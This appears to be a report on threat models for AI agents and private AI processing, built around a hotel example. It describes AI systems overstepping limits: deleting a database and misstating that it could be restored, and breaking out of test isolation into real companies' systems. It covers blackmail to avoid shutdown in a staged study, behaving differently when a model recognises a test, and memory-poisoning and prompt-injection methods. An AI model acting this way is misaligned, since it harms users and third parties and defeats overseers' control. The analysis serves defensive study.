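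In one situation, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's valid credential sat in a nearby file. Agents misused the credential in 1% to 6% of tests, depending on the model. In another, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, without requesting a change. Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. Across all situations and models, the rate of the behaviour being tested ranged from 1% to 94%, although about 70% of tests received the lowest possible score for general overeagerness.

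These rates are better evidence of what affects oversteps than of how common they are in ordinary work, because Lim and Neo set up each situation to provoke one. The situation affected the scores more than the choice of model did, which suggests that a hotel could prevent some oversteps by keeping passwords out of files the agent can read.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) presents a larger benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that cover 24 kinds of overstep. Each task has traps that detect when an agent goes out of scope. Both projects weaken the argument that accidents are too hard to test and that a catalogue should therefore list only attacks.

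### Approval fatigue and the case for an automatic check

Anthropic uses "approval fatigue" to mean the decision fatigue that sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission. In March, it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they are paying attention. Many had also given up on the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

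To test approval fatigue more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 that auto mode would have allowed, and neither caught the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

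The study is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing, but the exact gap would probably be different for a developer at work. The testers were using an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with access to the hotel's live database.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real oversteps are often ambiguous. In March, Anthropic published a test on 52 real oversteps, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. Even if the sample were random, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample wasn't random, because it couldn't include oversteps that nobody noticed.

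In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Oversteps are hard to define because it is similarly difficult to judge what a user has agreed to. When a user says "clean up", people can reasonably disagree about how much that covers.

Anthropic weighed these misses against interruptions. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but possibly a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

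### What the production figures can show

The August article also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and some in auto mode. Anthropic started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model then graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity grade of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

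These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often Claude Code causes harm across all sessions. They also may not show which mode is safer. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate overall despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session, or how many sessions it graded. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks.

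Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, with permission checks turned off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, so most of the protection in this test came from the models themselves. Running the same 72 scenarios ten times is also weaker evidence than running 720 different attacks.

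Anthropic paid for all of this work and published it to justify a change to its product, though it used outside firms for part of the testing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but asks for more independent confirmation, particularly on prompt injection. Willison himself looks for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

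### Incidents with no attacker

In the best-known accident with a coding agent, Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025. The user, Jason Lemkin, reported that the agent also wrongly said the data couldn't be restored. The deletion was an overstep, because he had forbidden changes, while the wrong answer about recovery was probably a mistake. Each needs a different protection. The agent shouldn't have been able to delete the database, and someone should have checked the backups without relying on the agent.

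In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to tests of the models' hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way onto the internet through a shared software store. They also used the store to share discoveries and ask each other for help. They then looked for the answers to their test on other companies' systems.

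The agents kept going largely because their tasks were hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents already had the correct answer but mistakenly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. Much of the intrusion, though a serious overstep, therefore couldn't have improved their scores.

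The message board also shows how effects can carry over between sessions without an attacker. Agents in separate runs read notes left by other agents and took on their goals. When OpenAI rebuilt the software store for security reasons, it cleared the board without realising how important the board was, and the agents built a new one.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them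 to enter a security company's database.

In 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access for this test.

In all of the 2026 cases, testers had asked a model to attack something, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. These cases are poor evidence of how Claude Code would behave while tidying up a hotel's database, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour seen in them is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic also studied three incidents in depth and found that auto mode would have blocked two of them.

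### When an error becomes misalignment

In 2025, the main evidence that a model might pursue a goal of its own came from staged experiments. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

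The setting was highly artificial. The researchers placed the compromising fact prominently in a small set of emails and left the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. They knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. The experiments showed that models could deliberately choose a harmful action while acknowledging in their reasoning that it was wrong, but not how often this would happen outside the laboratory.

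Later training greatly reduced the behaviour in tests of this kind. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models directly on cases resembling the test improved their scores on it but not their results in separate audits. A good score on a known scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in new ones.

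The incidents of 2026 raised a different problem, because it was unclear whether the models had made mistakes or were misaligned. On 30 July, Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there were clearer signs that the systems were real, but it did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

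Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task it had been given.

This is a broader meaning of "misalignment" than the one in the auto mode threat model, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. Mythos 5 would count as severely overeager by the March definition, but it was misaligned by the September one, under which Anthropic's statement that it didn't see misalignment in practice no longer holds. The two documents will seem to contradict each other to a customer who doesn't know that the term changed.

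Newer models take harmful actions less often but still take them. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace tests, according to its safety overview for the model. In the system card (the report released with a new model) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

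Tests may also understate the problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers can't easily correct the test results for it.

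### Threat modelling or safety engineering

People who work on these systems disagree about whether to treat such failures as threats. Vassilev and colleagues left them out of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. Willison regards accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about prompt injection. OpenAI's plans for Astra list both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as ways the model could cause cyber harm.

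The argument for treating accidents separately from attacks is that accidents already have their own disciplines. Reliability engineers measure how often a component fails and add backups, and safety engineers look for combinations of faults that could injure someone. Neither group has to assume an adversary. A combined list might also let a good result on one problem hide a poor result on another. Auto mode stopped every attack in the Trajectory Labs test but missed about one in six real oversteps, and an average of the two would be useless to an operator.

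Anthropic argues that the four causes belong in a single list because the defence against each is to block the action. This is persuasive for decisions about access. The hotel's developer can't know in advance why Claude Code might try to delete live bookings, but should probably forbid it whatever the cause.

The argument is less persuasive once something has gone wrong. If the cause was a planted instruction, the hotel has to find the source and check what else it affected. If the agent overstepped, its maker may need to train it differently. Anthropic's incidents needed both kinds of response. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, but also that Claude should have behaved properly when the isolation failed.

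The disagreement depends largely on whether a failure adapts to the defences against it. Reliability calculations often assume that it doesn't, as with a faulty disk, which fails the same way whether or not there is a backup. An agent that mixes up two guests doesn't adapt either, since a confirmation step won't make it try something else. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident responded to each obstacle by looking for another route, much as a human intruder would, and the agent in Anthropic's log searched for other credentials after a login error. Security engineers have more experience with this kind of behaviour, so oversteps and misalignment belong in a threat model even if a team prefers to handle simple mistakes elsewhere.

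An agent that misbehaves during one organisation's work can also break into another organisation's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that the company believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. Hugging Face's defenders still had to deal with stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. A threat model based on a list of who would want to attack Hugging Face could easily have missed OpenAI's test agents.

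Anthropic covers misalignment both in the four causes for Claude Code and in a separate threat model for high-stakes settings. In that threat model, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a series of claims that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Separating the two seems sensible, because a developer deciding what Claude Code may delete needs different kinds of evidence from a company deciding whether to release a model.

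### What the auto mode threat model leaves out

The four causes all concern dangerous actions, so they don't cover a subtle error in the code that Claude Code writes for the hotel's booking site. The March document also doesn't mention malicious users, dishonest staff at Anthropic or stored project instructions.

Claude Code loads stored project instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. A team might use it to record that nobody should touch the live database. Such instructions can reduce oversteps, though not reliably. When Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against overriding file protections, two of the three models stopped overriding them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

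A CLAUDE.md file can also carry a harmful instruction from one session to the next. The March definition of prompt injection includes text in files, so it arguably covers an instruction that an outsider planted there. But according to Anthropic's current documentation, CLAUDE.md steers both the agent and the automatic check, which gives it more authority than an ordinary file. Auto mode has a documented safeguard against a similar threat. It ignores its own settings when they come from files in the project's folder, because otherwise someone could supply a project that loosened the rules. Anthropic doesn't explain in either document how far a team should trust a CLAUDE.md file that came with someone else's code.

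The opposite problem is a safety instruction that doesn't last. If the hotel's developer says "don't deploy yet" in conversation, auto mode treats this as a limit. But Claude Code condenses earlier messages during a long session to save space, and Anthropic warns that this can remove the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must last.

The four causes leave out malicious users because the check is designed to compare the agent's actions with what the user wants. If a dishonest developer asked Claude Code to copy the guest list to a private account, the action would match the user's intent. By August, Anthropic had narrowed this gap by adding a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending secrets outside the organisation. Administrators can also set rules that individual developers can't override. These measures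 limit what a dishonest developer can do through the agent, but the developer could still copy the list by hand.

Dishonest staff at the provider are harder for a customer to guard against. The August risk report claims that there is a low risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which presumably includes sabotage by an employee. The Claude Code documents don't include this claim.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour as a matter of policy. In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) recalls that Anthropic announced hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's usefulness for some AI research, then withdrew them after criticism. Some users have since accused newer Claude models of silently sabotaging their projects. If the hotel's developer received unexpectedly poor work from an agent, they would find it difficult to tell whether the model had made a mistake, pursued its own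 goal or followed a restriction its maker had chosen not to disclose.

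## Private AI processing at Apple and WhatsApp, and the question of insiders

A customer of Claude Code has little protection against dishonest staff at the provider, but Apple and Meta have each designed an AI service to keep users' data unreadable even to the people who run the servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Meta's Private Processing runs AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. These two designs are the main counterexamples to the claim that published threat models leave out insiders.

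Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) is the main account of PCC. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) describes the system's extension to Google's data centres. Meta describes its own system in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last revised on 20 October 2026.

### Why Apple did not rely on access rules

A messaging service can use end-to-end encryption to stop its own staff from reading messages, because only the users' devices hold the keys. But an AI server has to decrypt a request before its model can summarise the text.

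Providers have usually protected the decrypted text with access rules for staff, which Apple considers too weak. During an outage, administrators need powerful emergency access, and it is very hard to limit what they do with it. Someone backing up a failing server could copy users' data by accident. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access. If a new version of the software started to log users' requests, outsiders would have no way to notice.

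### How the servers keep staff out

Suppose the hotel's manager asks WhatsApp to summarise forty unread messages from the staff group. Before the phone sends them, it checks what software the server is running. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software, and the processor signs it with a key specific to that chip. The signed fingerprint is called an attestation. The phone sends the messages only if the attestation is valid, and it encrypts them so that only that server can decrypt them.

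Private Processing runs on AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips, inside virtual machines whose memory the host computer can't read. A technician who logged in to the host would therefore find only encrypted data in main memory. Meta acknowledges that the graphics chips' own memory and some of the links between chips are unencrypted. It relies partly on the chips' packaging and speed to make interception difficult.

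Both companies have removed remote login from the machines that process requests. Apple also left out debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so its staff receive only measurements and log entries that Apple specified in advance. Meta's engineers use a restricted diagnostic tool, and a filter lets a log message leave the machine only if it matches an approved pattern. The tool and the filter are part of the attested software, so an engineer can't weaken them on a running server unnoticed.

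The servers keep nothing after they respond. Apple's software deletes the data from each request, and at every restart the server encrypts its disk with a new random key, which makes any remaining data unreadable. Meta's servers have no database for requests, and Meta turned off the cache that could carry parts of one prompt over to the next. If the manager asks a follow-up question, the phone resends the earlier conversation.

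A dishonest employee who had taken control of one server would still need the manager's request to arrive there. To prevent anyone from steering it to that server, both systems send connection requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address. An anonymous credential proves that the request comes from a legitimate user without revealing which one. In Apple's system, the phone also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers. Meta lets some features connect directly once the system has chosen a server. This can reveal the phone's address to Meta, which then relies on random server selection and limits on retries to prevent steering.

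Public logs protect against a dishonest software release. Apple records the fingerprint of every production release in a log that nobody can alter undetected, and publishes the software within 90 days. Users' devices reject any server whose software isn't in the log. If an Apple engineer built a version that copied prompts, it would receive no requests unless Apple logged it, in which case researchers could examine it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log for WhatsApp. Meta notes that this log lacks the mathematical structure that lets outsiders prove nobody has rewritten earlier entries, so users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty.

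Apple's move to Google's data centres made Google's staff possible insiders. Apple keeps control of the software there and records all the hardware in a ledger. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to fake it. In June, Apple said it was still phasing in these protections over the summer.

### WhatsApp's assets, adversaries and scenarios

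Meta's white paper contains a threat model in the usual sense. The primary asset is the user's messages, including drafts. The secondary assets are the software and hardware that protect the messages, the host computers and the cryptographic keys. Meta lists three types of adversary:

1. malicious or compromised insiders with access to Meta's infrastructure
2. outside companies and suppliers with access to parts of it
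3. malicious users who target other users

It then describes 17 scenarios in four groups:

| Group | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Platform | Attacking the service over the network; prompt injection |
| System software | Leaking messages through logs; sabotaging the source code or build system; compromising third-party software |
| Privileged access | Falsifying the clock; attacking from the host computer; breaking the processor's isolation; tampering with a machine physically; supplying compromised hardware |
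| System level | Loading code that the attestation doesn't cover; stealing a server's private key; running unlogged software; restoring an old version with known flaws; steering one user's requests; identifying users through side channels; identifying users through specially made credentials |

Five of the 17 explicitly mention insiders, four at Meta and one at hardware vendors. In one, a Meta employee gives the hotel's manager a uniquely marked credential to recognise the manager's requests later. The phone checks credentials against keys it gets from another company, so Meta can't easily give one user a special set of keys.

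Meta openly excludes collusion between its insiders and its hardware vendors from its threat model, although the whole attestation depends on the vendors' keys. Critics doubt that users should have to trust so many companies. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, is most concerned about an insider threat at Meta itself. It points out that Meta also faces political pressure and legal compulsion, and that end-to-end encryption exists so that users needn't trust the company at all.

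*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also says that these systems offer much weaker protection than end-to-end encryption and that users can't fully verify any of them today. WhatsApp is an example, because Meta writes the app that performs the phone's checks, and those checks are only as good as the app.

Some business services make a similar promise. Cohere's *Security Model* covers a service that runs models on dedicated servers, and it lists a privileged insider at the cloud provider or at Cohere among the threats the service is meant to stop.

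### What outside reviewers found

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before it launched. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke WhatsApp's privacy model, all of which Meta has patched. The firm's general lesson is that a genuine attestation reveals nothing about data that a server loads but leaves out of the fingerprint, so an attacker who controls that data may be able to change what the server does. The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), includes its own threat model, which customers can compare with Meta's.

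Meta also hired NCC Group in January 2025. According to NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025), its review covered encryption, attestation and logging, as well as the choice of model and the system prompt templates. System prompts are standing instructions that an application adds to every conversation.

Apple publishes quarterly reports from an independent auditor on how it sets up and checks PCC's servers and protects the information inside them. The auditor explicitly gives no assurance about the performance or integrity of the AI services that run there. Apple also pays researchers who find flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one flaw that undermined PCC's privacy guarantees and earned its finder $150,000.

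Both systems had serious flaws despite careful planning, which is a reason not to take either design on trust. The findings also support publishing the software. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding such flaws at a conventional AI service, because they couldn't have examined the code that handles users' requests.

### Injected instructions and wrong answers

Meta's threat model includes prompt injection. The stated defence is that features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so a successful injection exposes nothing to outsiders. That is a good answer for a plain summary, because if a message in the staff group contained hidden instructions, the worst result would probably be a misleading summary on the manager's own phone.

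The answer is much weaker for web search, which the same white paper also describes. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The server sends this query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Five queries could still carry 500 characters, enough for a door code and a guest's name.

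An attacker who planted such an instruction wouldn't automatically receive the query, but Meta and the search company would, and Meta's staff are the people the system is supposed to keep out. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, although its wording might reveal it. Users can turn web search off and can see the exact queries, but they may not look until after a query has been sent. The threat model's claim that features share no data therefore needs an exception for search.

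Wrong output gets less attention. The system could keep a message private and still summarize it incorrectly, for example by giving the date of a fire inspection as Thursday when the message said Tuesday. None of the 17 scenarios covers this kind of error. The closest is a brief mention of "unexpected behaviors" by the model that plans searches. Meta also lists software for "integrity checks" and mentions models that classify inputs, but it doesn't list harmful output as a threat.

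Apple's two posts on PCC discuss neither prompt injection nor wrong answers. They are weaker evidence of an omission than Meta's white paper, because Apple also publishes a much longer Security Guide. According to ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to such documents, the guide has a page called "Anticipating Attacks". The auditor's statement, by contrast, explicitly excludes the AI's performance.

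A privacy design can reasonably concentrate on who can read the data, but omitting an agent's mistakes matters more as these systems take on agents' work. Apple now uses PCC for "agentic tool-use". If two guests were called Martin, an agent on such a server could draft an email containing one guest's itinerary and address it to the other. The wrong person would receive the itinerary even though all five of Apple's requirements were met.

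### Four kinds of insider

"Insider" covers people with very different kinds of access, and private processing protects against only some of them. The hotel could face all four:

| Insider | Example | Effect of private processing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff who read data | An engineer at the AI company reads the manager's messages | Blocks most ways of doing this |
| Provider's staff who change behaviour | An engineer edits the system prompt so that the assistant recommends a friend's laundry firm | Can make the change visible, but doesn't judge it |
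| Operator's administrators | The hotel's IT administrator exports stored conversations | Little, if the hotel stores them on its own systems |
| Employees who use an assistant | A clerk asks for a colleague's salary, and the assistant can open the payroll file | None |

Apple and Meta focus on threats from the provider's own staff. That makes sense for a consumer service, where the provider is also the operator and there are no separate administrators or employees. OpenClaw's maintainers do nearly the opposite and trust everyone who has logged in to the gateway.

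Apple describes plausible accidents and thefts to illustrate the danger from staff who can read data, but it names no actual incident. There is a well-documented case of staff changing a model's behaviour.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised.

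xAI already had a rule against this. Its process required a review of changes to the prompt, but someone had circumvented it, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted, so outsiders can't tell what the motive was. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

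Someone with access to the prompt changed what a chatbot told the public, and didn't need to steal data or break into a server to do it. A threat model with users' data as its only asset would miss this loss of integrity.

Meta's log would make this kind of secret change harder. WhatsApp's servers load a system prompt only after checking it against the log, so an employee who edited the prompt would also have to get the new version logged. But Meta keeps its models and the text of its prompts private, so researchers could see that a prompt had changed without being able to read the new instruction.

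xAI took the opposite approach after the incident and posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Anyone can now read them, but the posting alone doesn't prove that the running chatbot uses the same text. A provider that published its prompts and also logged their fingerprints would let outsiders check both.

### Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders

Insiders could also steal a model's weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) is a set of protections against the theft of weights that someone could use to cause catastrophic harm. A footnote in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined the standard, had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard's scope, meaning people who were both highly skilled and under a government's influence. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the footnote to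 exclude insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

This was a large change, because the standard no longer had to protect against a skilled engineer who acted alone for money. It also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied it. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes that first application, to Claude Opus 4. However, a skilled employee with legitimate access is among the hardest adversaries to stop, and an explicit exclusion is more useful to readers than a promise the company can't keep.

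Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has a different structure, so the 2025 footnote shouldn't be read as a description of the current policy. This version is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and its notes on the safety levels are in an appendix.

Private processing could help protect model weights as well as messages. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that a provider can encrypt a model so that only an attested server can decrypt it. An employee who wanted to copy the weights would then have to defeat the same protections that guard users' requests.

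### Whether ordinary controls are enough

Many security teams would say that an application's threat model doesn't need to include insiders, because companies already manage them through access control, audits and staff policy. In some cases this is right. If a hotel's reservations clerk is allowed to open the guest list and sells a copy, the assistant has made little difference. The hotel needs to limit who can see the list and dismiss people who sell it.

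Access control can fail when an assistant has its own account. The payroll system may reject the clerk's login but accept the assistant's, so the clerk can get payroll data by asking the assistant. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an employee in place of an outside attacker. The operator can largely solve it by running each query with the permissions of the person who asked. Even then, an assistant makes old mistakes in those permissions easier to exploit. A clerk might never find a badly protected folder alone, but the assistant can answer a single question by searching every folder the clerk can open.

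Staff policy and code review offer weaker protection for prompts than for conventional software. A sentence in a system prompt can change the answers every user gets, and a reviewer can't reliably predict its effect by reading it. People noticed the change to Grok quickly because the answers were obviously out of place. If an engineer had told a hotel assistant to slightly prefer one laundry firm, the instruction might have gone unnoticed for months. To catch such a change, reviewers would have to test the assistant's answers before and after each edit, and the operator would have to prevent anyone from skipping the test.

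To audit the clerk's use of the assistant, the hotel needs a record of what the clerk asked and what the assistant retrieved. But that record is a new collection of private conversations that a dishonest administrator could read. Apple and Meta avoid creating one, so they would have much less evidence if somebody misused the service. Meta lets WhatsApp users record their own requests and the matching attestations on their phones, but this option is off by default and wouldn't help an employer whose clerk hadn't turned it on. For its own assistant, the hotel would probably do best to keep full records for a short time and give access to someone other than the administrator who runs the assistant.

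## Assistant memory and harm that carries over between sessions

A hotel keeps logs so people can check what its assistant did. Many assistants also store notes for their own use, and a planted or mistaken note can cause harm weeks after the conversation that produced it.

### How a note reaches a later session

Persistent memory depends on ordinary software around the model. In some assistants, the model writes notes during the conversation by calling a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and writes notes on whatever seems worth keeping. The application then stores the notes as text in a file or database.

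When a new session starts, the application selects which notes to use. It may take all of them, pick those whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's request, or have a second model choose. It then loads the selected notes into the prompt with the user's message.

Suppose the hotel's manager reads an article about mattress care on the website of a company that makes mattresses:

1. The manager clicks a "Summarize with AI" button under the article. The link opens the assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source on hotel beds.
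2. The assistant summarises the article and stores a note that the user trusts this company's advice on beds.
3. Three weeks later, the manager asks which mattresses to buy for forty rooms. The application finds the note, because it is about beds, and adds it to the prompt.
4. The model recommends the company's mattresses first. The manager has forgotten the article and takes the answer for a neutral comparison.

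The first two steps obscure where the note came from. The request reaches the assistant as if the manager had typed it, and the assistant then stores the company's claim about itself as the manager's opinion. By the third step, nothing in the prompt distinguishes the note from a preference the manager really expressed.

Summarising also tends to remove the record that planted text came from an ordinary web page. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had several models condense outside content into memory notes without asking them to track how far to trust each source. In a test set based on banking, travel and office tasks, 95.8% to 100% of each model's notes presented that content as the user's own history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation. The models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

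### Companies that plant recommendations

The mattress example is based on a practice that Microsoft (2026) documented in February. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts (the report's introduction gives "over 50") meant to plant a promotional note in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the companies sold security products.

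Typical prompts combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive ones also inserted whole passages of marketing copy. Companies need no technical skill for this because free tools produce the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored a note or whether any recommendation changed. It also doesn't give the number of links its researchers reviewed, so readers can't tell from the counts how common the practice is. The true number of such prompts is probably higher, since a button on a web page shows up in email traffic only if somebody sends the link. However, results varied between assistants, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported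 earlier.

The companies in the report were all real businesses, which makes them unusual adversaries. They don't want the hotel's passwords or guest list, and they operate under their own names, so customers and regulators could hold them responsible. They may also regard the practice as normal marketing. The threat models discussed so far rarely name such an adversary. Parker's account of Chrome comes closest, because it includes advertisers among those who can put content in front of the agent.

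A filter that looks for malicious text has little to detect in these prompts, because only their origin makes them a problem. If the manager had personally asked the assistant to remember a good source on beds, storing the note would have been correct.

Microsoft describes a hypothetical finance officer who commits millions to a cloud supplier on the advice of an assistant with a note planted in its memory. It adds that an assistant told to trust a website may also trust comments that strangers post there.

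### Microsoft's taxonomy and its email experiment

Microsoft (2025) had warned about planted memories ten months earlier, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. The company's red team drew on attacks against Microsoft's own agents, discussions with other teams and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy lists 27 failure modes and marks which ones are new to agents. It separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society.

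Memory poisoning is one of the older security failures. The team tested it on an email assistant that was built with OpenAI's GPT-4o and could decide for itself what to store. They first sent the assistant one email telling it to forward future messages about the company's code to an outside address. They then sent 30 ordinary emails, 10 of which concerned code and called for a reply.

The assistant forwarded 4 of the 10. In the other six cases, it answered without checking its memory. The team then changed the system prompt to encourage the assistant to search its memory before every reply, and the success rate rose above 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

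Ten emails are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The reason for the increase is more informative. The attack worked better after a change that developers would normally consider an improvement, because an assistant that uses its memory more reliably also uses planted notes more reliably.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven failure modes after a year of tests on deployed agents. The red team observed memory poisoning "at high frequency", often combined with indirect prompt injection, but Microsoft doesn't give success rates.

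The taxonomy also covers harm that memory causes without an attacker, which doesn't fit well under OWASP's entry on memory poisoning. In one of the taxonomy's safety failures, an assistant stores a user's prejudices and later repeats them to the user. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related loop, in which an agent mentions something it has stored about the user and the user's reply strengthens the stored profile. For example, if the hotel's assistant wrongly noted that a guest was vegetarian and kept suggesting vegetarian restaurants, it might treat the guest's polite thanks as confirmation.

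### How long a planted note keeps working

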